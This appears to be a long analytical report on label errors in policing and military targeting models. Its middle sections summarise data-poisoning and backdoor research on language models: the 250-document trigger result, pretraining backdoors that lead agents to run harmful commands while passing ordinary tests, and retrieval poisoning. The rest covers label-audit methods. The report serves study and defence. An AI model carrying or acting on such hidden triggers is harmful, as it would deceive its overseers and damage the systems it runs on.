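The correction requires a department to know how likely it was to visit each district, and every district must have some chance of a visit. If all patrols go to the leading district, district B produces no new records to weight. The correction also assumes that officers who visit a place find crime at the true rate. An officer who knows that software has marked a street as dangerous may search more people there, and so record more crime per visit even if no more crime occurs. Falsified records also violate this assumption, and the correction can't fix them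 because it adjusts only for how often officers visited. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might fail if recorded crime does not follow the true rates.

### Replies from the vendor and from researchers

PredPol has repeatedly rejected such criticism. It told The Markup (2021) that its algorithm uses no data on race, which "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" seen with other models. That doesn't answer the objection about feedback, because the urn model also uses no data on race, only counts of crimes by place. The Markup makes a fairer point, that Lum and Isaac did not study predictions police had actually used. Few independent studies have examined real predictions, because the companies have not released their raw data.

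Police could instead train the software only on crimes that victims report. A burglary victim calls the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so patrols no longer generate the labels, which breaks the feedback loop. Mixing reported crimes with crimes that patrols discover also helps. If both count equally and patrols are split between Oakland's busiest and second-busiest districts, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busiest about 60% of patrols, when the correct share is 57%. If the split is between the busiest district and the randomly chosen one, the busiest gets 66%, when the correct share is 61%.

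Those results depend on people reporting crime equally readily everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues doubt. If victims report 60% of crimes in one district and 30% in another with the same amount of crime, the first will get two thirds of the patrols. That error stays the same size from round to round, which is an improvement, but more data won't remove it. Drug possession also rarely has a victim to report it.

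Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler's *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* used a randomized controlled trial instead of a simulation. Such a trial can measure whether police who follow the software arrest different people from police who don't, which is the right test of whether the software adds bias to existing practice. But both groups work in a city that earlier policing has already shaped, so the trial would show no difference if the software faithfully reproduced an existing bias. A short trial could also miss an effect that builds up over years of retraining.

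### Labels assigned after a strike

A military that trains a model on its own past strikes could create the same feedback loop with weaker checks. The false labels in Los Angeles were discovered because a mother could complain and a supervisor could watch a video of what her son had said. A man killed in a strike can't contest his label, and the soldiers who attacked may never learn who he was.

Some armies fill that gap by assuming that the dead were enemies, as +972's sources said Israeli troops did in Gaza. A model trained on such counts would create a worse feedback loop than the one in Oakland. A patrol that finds no crime adds nothing to the records, so a quiet district produces fewer records per visit. When an army counts the dead as enemies by default, every deadly strike adds a positive label. Two neighbourhoods would then look equally dangerous per strike even if one contained no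 militants, and the records would seem to confirm the initial choice of targets.

Suppose a model picks 100 people, 60 of them militants, and all 100 die in strikes. The army records each as a militant unless someone proves otherwise, which happens for five. The file now lists 95 people as militants, 35 of them wrongly, and the model's precision appears to be 95% instead of 60%. If an engineer adds those 95 labels to the training data, the next model will learn to look for more people like the 35 who were mislabeled.

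Ensign and colleagues' correction would not help, because it depends on a visit revealing what is there, and a strike doesn't reveal whether the person killed was a militant. Somebody would have to investigate a random sample of strikes, using evidence other than the intelligence that led to them, and count unresolved cases as unknown.

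## Poisoning experiments: how much a few false labels can change

Paid informants and police officers who falsify records usually aren't thinking of any model that might learn from them. In data poisoning, by contrast, an attacker alters the training data to change what a model does. The number of labels he needs to alter depends on his goal. He may want the model to make more mistakes in general, to misclassify one chosen person or object, or to have a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

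The evidence on poisoning comes mostly from theorems and from researchers who poisoned models they had trained themselves. The public documents and testimony about SKYNET, Lavender and Maven describe loose, mistaken and outdated labels, but none describes an enemy altering the training data. This is only weak evidence that no enemy has done so, because the operators keep their training data secret and a competent attacker would try to go unnoticed.

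### Making a model worse in general

Kearns and Li proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below e once an adversary who can replace whole examples controls a share e/(1 + e) of the training data. For an error of 10%, that share is about 9.1%. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and one kind of case makes up 10% of real cases. The adversary supplies 91 examples of that kind with the wrong label, and the 909 honest examples include about 91 of that kind with the right label. The learner can only guess between the two labels, and if it guesses wrong, it mislabels 10% of real cases.

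An adversary who can change only labels, but can choose which ones, sometimes needs about half as many. Diochnos gives an example with a model that uses only the number of yes-or-no features present in a case, so it must give the same answer to every case with the same count. The adversary picks groups of cases with the same count that together make up 10% of all cases, and flips slightly more than half of the labels in each group. A learner that follows the majority then gets every case in those groups wrong, so altering just over 5% of the labels causes an error of 10%. The example requires many features and a large sample. If the examples the adversary could alter were picked at random, Sloan's theorem would apply, and enough data would overcome any share below one half.

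These are worst cases. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured what happens to language models when part of their training text is corrupted without any particular target. They trained pairs of models that differed only in the corruption and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text. The damage approximately followed

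relative increase in perplexity = C × (corrupted share)^a,

where a was not a whole number and varied with the model's size and the length of training.

The exponent a determines how much cleaning the data reduces the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that a should generally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the corrupted share and the clean model is at a proper optimum. Removing nine tenths of the corruption would then cut the damage by a factor of 100. They get smaller exponents in a simplified model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Clipping extreme values limits the influence of false examples, but it also discards some of the useful information in the rare genuine ones. For one setting of how common the extremes are, the exponent is 4/3 when data are ample and 3/5 when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number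 of features. The same cleaning would then cut the damage by a factor of about 22 in the first case and about 4 in the second.

Real targets are also rare and unusual, so a targeting model might face the same trade-off. But the experiments measured text prediction, and nobody has shown that a targeting model's errors follow this law.

### Changing the verdict on one case

Suppose a file of 10,000 people includes 40 long-distance traders, all correctly labelled "not a courier", and the model gives the same answer for everyone with a trader's travel habits. An attacker who relabels 21 of the traders changes the model's answer for all 40. This alters 0.21% of the labels and lowers the model's overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The correct labels for the other 9,960 people don't prevent it. Analysts who mislabel most traders, like the analysts in the border town, would do the same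 damage without an attacker.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and decides by whether the total is above a cut-off. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tried to find, for each test case, the smallest number of training labels somebody would have to change so that some linear classifier fits all the altered labels and gives the case the wrong verdict. They call this number the robustness of the training data for that case.

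In their most striking example, the test digit is a handwritten zero and the training set contains 1,404 zeros and fours. They used their tool to find that changing two training labels from "0" to "4" is enough for a linear classifier to fit the data and call the test digit a four.

This shows that such a classifier exists, but an ordinary training procedure might pick a different one that fits the altered labels equally well. Gupta and colleagues therefore also retrained classifiers on the altered labels and counted how often they got the wanted verdict. They used 15 datasets, of which these are seven:

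| Dataset | Training labels | Average number of labels changed | Share changed | Wanted verdict after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 38 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Essay scores (language-model features) | 11,678 | 351 | 3.0% | 22% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Clothing, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
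| Film reviews (word features) | 6,920 | 1,758 | 25.4% | 99% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |

Attacks that changed few labels were unreliable. In the datasets where the tool changed less than 5% of the labels on average, retraining gave the wanted verdict between 17% and 55% of the time. On the census data, changing more labels at random sharply lowered overall accuracy without making the wanted verdict more likely.

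The larger numbers in the table overstate how many labels an attacker needs to change. They are upper bounds, because the tool may miss a better solution. The definition also requires a classifier that fits every altered label. When two classes overlap, even a classifier trained on unaltered labels gets some of them wrong, and the count includes those errors. An older method by Yang, Xu and Yu doesn't require a perfect fit, but the attacker must know the model under attack. On the film reviews it changed an average of 67 labels, just under 1% of the total, and the retrained model gave the result the attacker wanted 61% of the time. So a targeted attack that changes about 1% of the labels can succeed more often than not, at least against a simple model whose design the attacker knows.

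The attacker in these experiments can also see the training set and change any label in it. An enemy who feeds stories to an informant doesn't know who else is in the file, and some of his stories will never become labels. Honest mistakes are even less likely to fall on the labels that would change the result. If two of the 1,404 digits were mislabeled at random, the chance that they would be the two in the example is about one in a million, although other pairs might have the same effect.

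### One false entry among seven

An enemy needs less luck when the list of positives is short. The NSA trained its first SKYNET models on seven known courier phones, and a single false entry among seven is 14% of the positives. When the team left out one real courier to test the model, the false entry would have been one of six, or 17%. (Nothing in the slides indicates that any of the seven was false.)

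With 100,000 random phones as negatives, one false courier is only 0.001% of the training examples, far below Kearns and Li's 9.1%. That small share would give an agency no good reason to consider itself safe, because the random phones contain almost no information about what couriers do.

The effect is easy to calculate for the centroid model, which averaged the known couriers' features. Suppose that six real couriers connect to 40 cell towers each, and that the seventh entry is a lorry driver who connects to 180. The average rises from 40 to 60, so the model will select people who connect to 50% more towers than real couriers do. With one lorry driver in a list of 700, the average would be 40.2.

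The lorry driver's false label would affect a random forest too, even though a forest doesn't average the couriers. In the usual design, about 63% of the trees would have him in their training data. Training would favour rules that group him with the couriers, and those rules would also flag other lorry drivers.

Testing wouldn't expose the mistake either. When the team held out the false entry, a model that correctly gave the lorry driver a low score would appear to have missed a courier.

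### Backdoors from 250 documents

A backdoored model gives normal answers unless its input contains a trigger. For example, a backdoored image model might recognise every rocket launcher except those with a certain marking. The largest experiment on how much planted data a backdoor requires used language models, which learn by predicting the next word, so that word serves as the label.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers, mainly at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, scattered at random and meant to make the model produce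 gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Larger models received more clean text, as they do in practice, so the planted documents made up a smaller share of their training text.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. The team gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted an increase above 50 as a success, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200. The effect was about the same across model sizes, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest.

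The example of the 40 traders suggests an explanation. To change how the model classifies the traders, the attacker has to add more false labels than there are correct ones. A made-up trigger phrase appears in no clean document, so there are no correct examples to outnumber, however much clean text is added. Another possible reason, according to the researchers, is that larger models learn from fewer examples.

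In smaller experiments, the researchers also found that the effect depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

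Later papers often repeat the figure of 250. It appears in the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), and *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) cites the finding that the number is nearly constant. Both cite the same experiment, so they don't independently confirm its result. The second paper also presents an attack closer to threat classification, in which a poisoned language model misclassifies security alerts.

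The 250-document result has serious limits as evidence about targeting. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and training a model to mistake one kind of vehicle for another might take more or fewer examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into a usable assistant. A targeting file may have fewer than 250 positive examples in total. Even so, engineers probably shouldn't judge the danger to a targeting model by the percentage of false examples.

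An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted on a public web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant text on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, and the paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million. The public cannot add text to intelligence files in this way, but someone who can influence an informant may need to get only one entry accepted.

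### A follow-up with agents

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a planted behaviour survives later clean training. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text on which they trained three models, aiming to make each model run a harmful command when a trigger appeared. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out commands on a computer. Two of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando, had also worked on the 250-document study.

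They tried a rare string of symbols as a trigger, and also ordinary text that could turn up naturally where the agent works. These are the success rates after all the clean training, using the more effective of two kinds of planted document:

| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

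A success here means that the agent ran the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts at the same task. This measure suits an agent that meets the trigger many times, but it overstates the backdoor's reliability on a single attempt. If the agent had an independent 5% chance of running the command on each attempt, the success rate over 32 attempts would be 81%.

The experiment also used far more planted text: a share of 0.1% was about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the share to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes ran the command, but the 92.7% figure does not apply to that amount. A backdoor that produces a useful action and survives later training may therefore need much more than 250 documents.

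All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the rise in the table suggests that larger models retain such a pattern better. The models the armed forces buy may be much larger than 4 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the trend continues linearly, or at all, at those sizes.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

The poisoned agents were as capable as clean ones. On general tests after the first stage of training, the 4-billion-parameter models trained on the planted text averaged 58.5%, and those trained without it averaged 58.3%. When the trigger was absent, the poisoned agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples, so an engineer who tested one would have no reason to suspect it.

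The trigger is also hard to guess. In the language-switching experiment, phrases that resembled the trigger mostly failed to set off the switch, so a tester who came close would usually still see normal behaviour.

A random audit sample has the same problem. If a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 pictures, a test with 10,000 random pictures has only about a 10% chance of including it. Even then, the engineer will see one wrong answer among thousands, with nothing to distinguish it from an ordinary mistake. A trigger that occurs naturally is more dangerous in use, but it is also more likely to appear in test data from the place where the model will work. That is a reason to test there and to look for errors that share an unusual feature.

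The researchers also trained matching models without the planted text, and those never produced the command, which showed that the text caused the behaviour. An agency that suspected a particular source could likewise retrain its model without that source's examples and compare the two models' answers, provided it had recorded where each example came from.

Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. It slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the planted examples had been mixed into the training. It had almost no effect on the backdoors in the agents. With ordinary text as the trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after practice on tasks with checkable results.

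### Defences during training

An engineer can try to train a model that depends less on any single label. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) does this with a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on certain training examples, mostly those closest to it. In every round of training, a simulated attacker finds the examples with the most influence on the boundary and flips the labels of a few of them, chosen at random. The model then adjusts to the altered labels.

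Bal and colleagues report that as the attacker's budget grew, their method stayed more accurate than other robust methods and than RoBERTa, a widely used language model. The method takes considerably more computation because each round involves an optimisation problem. This problem becomes hard to solve exactly on large datasets, so they use a faster approximation. The method is also less suited to a file with only seven positives, because nearly every courier may be among the most influential examples, and a model that learned to withstand the loss of several would have little left to learn from.

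Other methods offer a guarantee, known as a certified bound, that up to a certain number of altered labels cannot change a verdict. Levine and Feizi proposed one in 2020 that splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. An altered label can affect only the model trained on its part. Suppose 51 models vote on whether a phone belongs to a courier, with 40 voting "not a courier" and 11 voting "courier". An attacker would have to change the votes of at least 15 models to reverse the verdict, so it is safe against any 14 altered labels.

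However, each model is trained on only about a fiftieth of the data. With seven known couriers, at least 44 of the 51 models would be trained without a single one. The guarantee also covers only changes to the existing file. If the labels in that file were already wrong and led to a wrong verdict, the guarantee would apply equally to that verdict.

Gupta and colleagues instead take a finished dataset and calculate a guaranteed minimum number of labels that would have to change to alter a prediction. Their tool divides the training set into parts, finds the exact number of changes needed in each and adds them up. On the census data, it showed that more than 500 labels would have to change to alter the prediction for 5% of the test cases, but it gave no guarantee for 85% of them. They also prove that the exact minimum is hard to compute in general, so probably no fast method always finds it.

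On an ordinary eight-core computer, the tool took less than two minutes per case to calculate the upper bound and less than four to calculate the guaranteed minimum. At that speed, checking the 100 highest-scoring phones in a list would take under ten hours, if the model were linear and the data of similar size. The researchers suggest that someone who disputes a decision could ask which few labels it depends on and check whether they are true. An officer could do the same before acting on a score, and might find that the case against a man depends on two entries from one informant.

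Filtering tries to remove false examples before training. One approach compares each label with those of the most similar examples and changes it if it differs. When Gupta and colleagues tried this, their average upper bound rose on only two of the 15 datasets and fell on the rest. Their definition may explain part of the fall, because cleaning removes labels that no linear classifier would have fitted, which lowers the count even if an attack becomes no easier. Still, the result doesn't support relying on such a filter against a targeted attack. If most of a group has been mislabelled, whether deliberately or out of habit, the filter will change the few remaining true labels to false ones.

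Filters for large text collections also have a base-rate problem, because planted documents are so rare. Suppose that a collection of 100 million documents includes 250 planted ones, and that a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly removing 1% of the rest. Only 25 planted documents get through, fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiment. But the filter also discards a million good documents to remove 225 bad ones, and nobody could check that many by hand to learn what the attacker had tried to do. An agency can, however, investigate every entry on a list of seven couriers.

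### False reports that a model only reads

A false report can also mislead a model that never trained on it. Many language models retrieve documents from a collection and read them before answering a question. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents for each question it targeted.

The figures of five and 250 documents measure different things. The five documents affect only the question they were written for, and only while they remain in the collection. Deleting the 250, however, would not change a model that had already trained on them.

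Maven Smart System uses language models to scan and summarise documents, so a fabricated report could reach a planner through a summary even if all the training data were sound. The summary might also omit the report's date or source, which would make the planner less likely to notice the problem than if he had read the original.

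## Methods for finding wrong labels without ground truth

An agency that doubts its labels can rarely look up the right answers, but it can compare what different sources said about the same people. If an interception unit, an informant and an allied service have each judged whether the same thousand men are couriers, where they agree and disagree gives some indication of how often each is wrong.

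### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The standard way to estimate sources' error rates without ground truth comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often the observers who compile patient records make mistakes when nobody knows the true answer. It uses a latent-class model, which estimates the accuracy of several sources from how often they agree. The model treats the true class of each case as hidden ("latent") and gives each source its own miss rate and false-alarm rate. A computer starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It then calculates each source's error rates as if the guess were right, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

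The method assumes that sources make mistakes independently of each other among cases with the same true class. For example, the informant must be no more likely to miss a real courier whom the interception unit also missed than one it identified. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the model as a simplified version of reality that has nevertheless been widely used to combine the answers of online workers.

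Three yes-or-no sources are enough in principle to estimate the seven unknowns: the base rate, three miss rates and three false-alarm rates. The sources can answer in eight patterns, from three yeses to three noes. The shares of these patterns must add up to 1, so they provide seven independent quantities to observe.

| Sources | Unknown quantities | Observable quantities | Spare observations |
|---|---|---|---|
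| 1 | 3 | 1 | none (2 too few) |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | none (2 too few) |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 6 |

With three sources, estimating the error rates uses every observation, leaving none to test whether the sources were independent. The model can therefore fit the data perfectly and still give wrong answers.

Having enough sources does not guarantee a solution. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) points out that every source must also carry some information about the truth. Even then, the data would be the same if every courier were really a non-courier, and vice versa, and every source were usually wrong. Assuming that one particular source does better than guessing rules out this possibility.

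Hanada and Futami also use a classic result that requires only two sources. The engineer splits the cases into two groups with different base rates, such as a border town and a farming district, and assumes that each source has the same error rates in both. That gives six unknowns and six observable quantities. But if analysts tend to mistake traders for couriers and most traders live in the town, the error rates will differ between the groups and the estimates will be wrong.

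### What happens when one source copies another

The calculation is easier to follow if each source is as likely to be wrong about a courier as about anybody else. Suppose the interception unit is right about 90% of the men, the informant about 80% and the allied service about 70%. (These numbers are invented.) Give a source +1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one. Its average mark is

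u = 2 × accuracy − 1,

which is 0.8 for the interception unit, 0.6 for the informant and 0.4 for the allied service. The engineer doesn't know these values, but she can count how often any two sources agree. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their marks multiply to +1. When they disagree, the marks multiply to −1. The average of these products is

pair score = agreement rate − disagreement rate.

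If the sources err independently, the pair score also equals the product of their two u values. The interception unit and the informant score 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, the interception unit and the allied service score 0.32, and the informant and the allied service score 0.24. The engineer can now work backwards:

u of the interception unit = √(0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8.

This is an accuracy of 90%, which is correct, and she found it without knowing the truth about any of the men. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this shortcut to combine cheap sources of training labels, such as keyword searches and rules of thumb. On tasks where the sources depended on one another in fairly simple ways, it recovered the model's parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier methods. However, with a thousand men, chance could easily move the score from 0.24 to 0.21 or 0.27,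 which would change the estimate for the interception unit to 93% or 88%.

Now suppose the allied service has no sources of its own and repeats whatever the informant says. The interception unit's pair score is 0.48 with each of the other two sources. The informant and the allied service never disagree, so their pair score is 1. The same formula gives the interception unit a u of √(0.48 × 0.48 ÷ 1) = 0.48 and the informant a u of √(0.48 × 1 ÷ 0.48) = 1.

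| Source | True accuracy | Estimate if all three are independent | Estimate if the allied service copies the informant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception unit | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Informant | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Allied service | 70% alone, 80% when copying | 70% | 100% |

The copying does more damage than an extra vote would, because it makes the informant look infallible and the interception unit, the best source, look mediocre. The two disagree about 26% of the men, and the interception unit is right in 69% of those disagreements, but an engineer who trusted the estimates would side with the informant every time. Her labels would be 80% correct, compared with 90% if she used the interception unit alone.

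Circular reporting creates this situation, as when a foreign service vouched for Curveball based on his own reports. Three sources leave no spare observations, so the engineer's only sign of trouble in the numbers would be the suspiciously perfect agreement. That agreement would be less obvious if the allied service changed a few answers at random.

### How well these estimates work

Latent-class models improve on a simple vote when the assumption of independence holds. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with three annotators per item. When the annotators' error rates depended on the true class, majority vote recovered 79.4% of the labels and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1%. The model estimates and corrects for an annotator's tendency to say yes too readily, which a vote count can't do.

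Estimated label error rates can also be used to correct a model's probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, among the people it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% really are targets. Hanada and Futami adjusted predictions from several kinds of model using only labels with simulated errors. On census income data, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 6.6 percentage points before the adjustment. Fitting the predictions to the faulty labels without correction increased the gap to 9.2 points, but correcting for the estimated error rates before fitting reduced it to 0.8.

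A further test used photographs that three people had each labelled, with no guarantee that their mistakes were independent. The corrected estimate still showed that calibration had become worse, whereas the uncorrected labels made it appear to have improved. The task was to tell animals from vehicles, so the annotators had little reason to share a false belief.

Dawid and Skene's method can do worse than a majority vote when sources share their mistakes. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) compared the two on answers from 13 programs built on language models, each given 160 multiple-choice exam questions. Six of the programs used the same weak model and got between 43% and 49% right. Four used a stronger model and got between 76% and 83%. A majority vote over all 13 was right 62.4% of the time, and Dawid and Skene's method was right 50.0% of the time. The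 method rated the six weak programs as the most reliable because they agreed with one another, and its answers matched their most common answer on 98.8% of the questions. The shared errors caused the poor result, since the same code beat majority vote on simulated programs that erred independently.

Adding more sources of the same kind helps very little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies panels of language models used as judges, cites the design effect, a formula from survey statistics. In its usual form it gives

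effective number of sources = number of sources ÷ [1 + (number of sources − 1) × correlation of their errors].

Ten sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones.

### Finding out which sources depend on each other

An engineer who knows that two sources share an origin can count them as one. Berti-Equille gave each family of programs about one vote in total, and accuracy on the exam questions rose to 71.6%. But this correction is wrong if the sources agree because they are accurate. When Berti-Equille added ten slightly altered copies of the strongest program, majority vote reached 80.8%, while the method that discounted the copies stayed at about 71% or 72%. Berti-Equille also tested two statistics that might have shown which case applied without using known answers, but they did little better than chance over 2,852 combinations of programs and tests.

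Shared mistakes are the best evidence that one source copied another. Accurate sources share many true answers, but they seldom share a false one by chance, because a question usually has several possible false answers. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, give an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copied a third that was mostly wrong, so a majority vote gave the wrong employer for three of the researchers.

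Their formulas show that a shared false answer can be much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true one. Suppose that two sources are each 80% accurate, that every question has five possible false answers, and that a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source. Compared with independent work, copying makes a shared true answer only 1.2 times as likely, but a shared false answer 20 times as likely. If the only answers are yes and no, each question has just one false answer, and the figure for a shared false answer drops to about four.

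Agencies should look for copying in the original reports, before anyone reduces them to labels such as "courier" or "not a courier". Two reports that misspell a village the same way or give the same wrong digit in a phone number are much stronger evidence of copying than two that only agree on the label.

Using shared mistakes to detect copying requires knowing which answers are wrong. Dong and colleagues handle this by alternating between estimating the truth and estimating who copied whom. This can fail when most sources are copiers, because their answers then look true. Berti-Equille added groups of simulated programs that all gave the same wrong answer to questions from a school science test. A method based on shared mistakes was right about 46% of the time, and one based only on how often programs agreed, whether right or wrong, was right about 72% of the time. A method given a record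 of which programs had a common origin did best, at about 86%.

Medical statisticians have tested whether the model's fit can reveal which sources depend on each other. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets with four medical tests, two of which made related errors on sick patients. Standard checks detected the related pair only 10% to 12% of the time. In 50% to 65% of datasets, they flagged the other two tests, which were independent. An agency that relied on these checks would often suspect the wrong sources of collusion. The model also underestimated the related tests' miss rates by a median of about nine percentage points, and by about 40 in some settings.

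Some models allow for dependence between annotators or tests, and they work best when the user specifies which ones are related. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found substantial improvements when they specified which tests were related. When the model had to infer this, it performed reasonably well with simple patterns but often failed to converge with complex ones. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) works through a case with two similar annotators and one different one, in which assuming independence leads to the opposite label. The method in *JABER* (2026) assigns odds to two explanations whenever annotators agree, that the label is right or that they share a bias, and updates those odds as new judgements arrive.

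Outside knowledge can also be a range for one source's accuracy. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses such a range for an established medical test whose performance earlier research had measured. An intelligence agency could do the same for an informant whose past claims have since been confirmed or disproved.

A simpler remedy is to find out the truth in a few cases. In Berti-Equille's experiment, choosing the program that did best on 20 questions with known answers gave 80.5% accuracy on the main exam, higher than any method of combining answers. An informant who knows only his own village can't replace the other sources in this way, but 20 well-checked cases could still show that the source that agrees most with the others is a poor one.

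Many intelligence files don't meet the conditions for any of these methods, because most names in them come from a single report. Informants also name only the people they suspect, and an engineer who counted their silence about everyone else as "not a courier" would be inventing answers.

### Confident learning

If each case has only one label, an engineer can compare the label with a model's prediction. Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang developed a widely used method of this kind, called confident learning. It has four steps:

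1. Split the file into parts, and score each part with a model trained only on the others, so that no model has seen the label it is checking.
2. For each class, average the scores that the model gives that class on the examples that carry its label. If the examples labelled "courier" get an average courier score of 0.7, then 0.7 is the threshold for "courier".
3. List every example whose score for a different class exceeds that class's threshold. These are the suspected errors, and their number also gives an estimate of how often one class gets the label of another.
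4. Remove or recheck the most suspicious labels, then train the model again.

Using a separate threshold for each class makes the method less sensitive to the model being generally more confident about one class than another. The theory behind the method assumes class-conditional noise.

In 2021, Northcutt and two colleagues applied confident learning, a method for finding likely label errors, to ten public test sets that researchers used to compare models. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Online workers who examined the flagged examples confirmed 51% of them as errors. Deleting every flagged example without review would therefore have removed about as many correctly labeled examples as mislabeled ones.

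The method works best on isolated mistakes. If one farm worker among thousands carries the label "courier", a model that has learned from the other farm workers will give him a low score, and the label will stand out. Mistakes that follow a rule look quite different. Suppose a file covers 10,000 people:

| Group | People | Labelled "courier" | Courier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real couriers | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
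| Innocent traders | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 |
| Innocent farm workers | 8,900 | 89 | 0.01 |

The model can't distinguish between the traders, so it gives them all a courier score of 0.60, the share of traders labelled "courier". The threshold is 0.58, the average courier score among people with that label. All 1,000 traders score above it, so the method misses the 600 false labels and flags the 400 traders whose labels are correct. It also correctly flags the 89 mislabelled farm workers. If the engineer changes every flagged label, the number of wrong labels will rise from 689 to 1,000.

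Related methods also gave disappointing results in some of the tests by Gupta and colleagues in 2025 and by Islam and colleagues in 2026.

A filter is more useful if it starts from trustworthy data and an expert can label the cases it finds doubtful. Without trustworthy data, the engineer needs a good model to find the bad labels, but needs good labels to train that model. Zhao and colleagues trained a label-checking model on a small batch known to be clean, then used it to screen later batches. They altered 40% of the later labels in a dataset of data-centre failures. Screening raised the main model's accuracy from 71% to 85%, and accuracy reached 91% when a simulated expert supplied the true labels for the most doubtful cases. However, the altered labels were random and the simulated expert was never wrong. An agency would also have to investigate real people to create its clean batch.

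### Audit samples

An audit sample can measure the error rate even when the errors follow a pattern, because somebody checks random entries by independent means. If a share e of all labels is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is

(1 − e)^n.

If 1% of the labels are wrong, the chance that 300 random checks find no errors is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So if they find none, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. The size of the file hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

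| Random checks, none of which finds an error | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Finding one error in 300 checks raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and finding ten raises it to about 5.6%. These limits are this tight only because the checks found few errors or none. Hoeffding's inequality, which Diochnos uses to bound the chance error in an average, applies whatever the true rate is, but it guarantees only that the rate found in 300 checks will be within about eight percentage points of the true rate.

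A low overall error rate can hide a group whose labels are all wrong. If one entry in 1,000 is labeled "courier", a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none of those entries, in which case the audit tests only the label "not a courier". The agency should draw a separate sample of the "courier" labels, and another for any group, such as traders, that it has reason to worry about. Each sample needs 300 checks to reach the 1% limit.

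All of these figures depend on the check being able to find the error. If it can't always do so, then

apparent error rate = true error rate × share of errors that the check detects.

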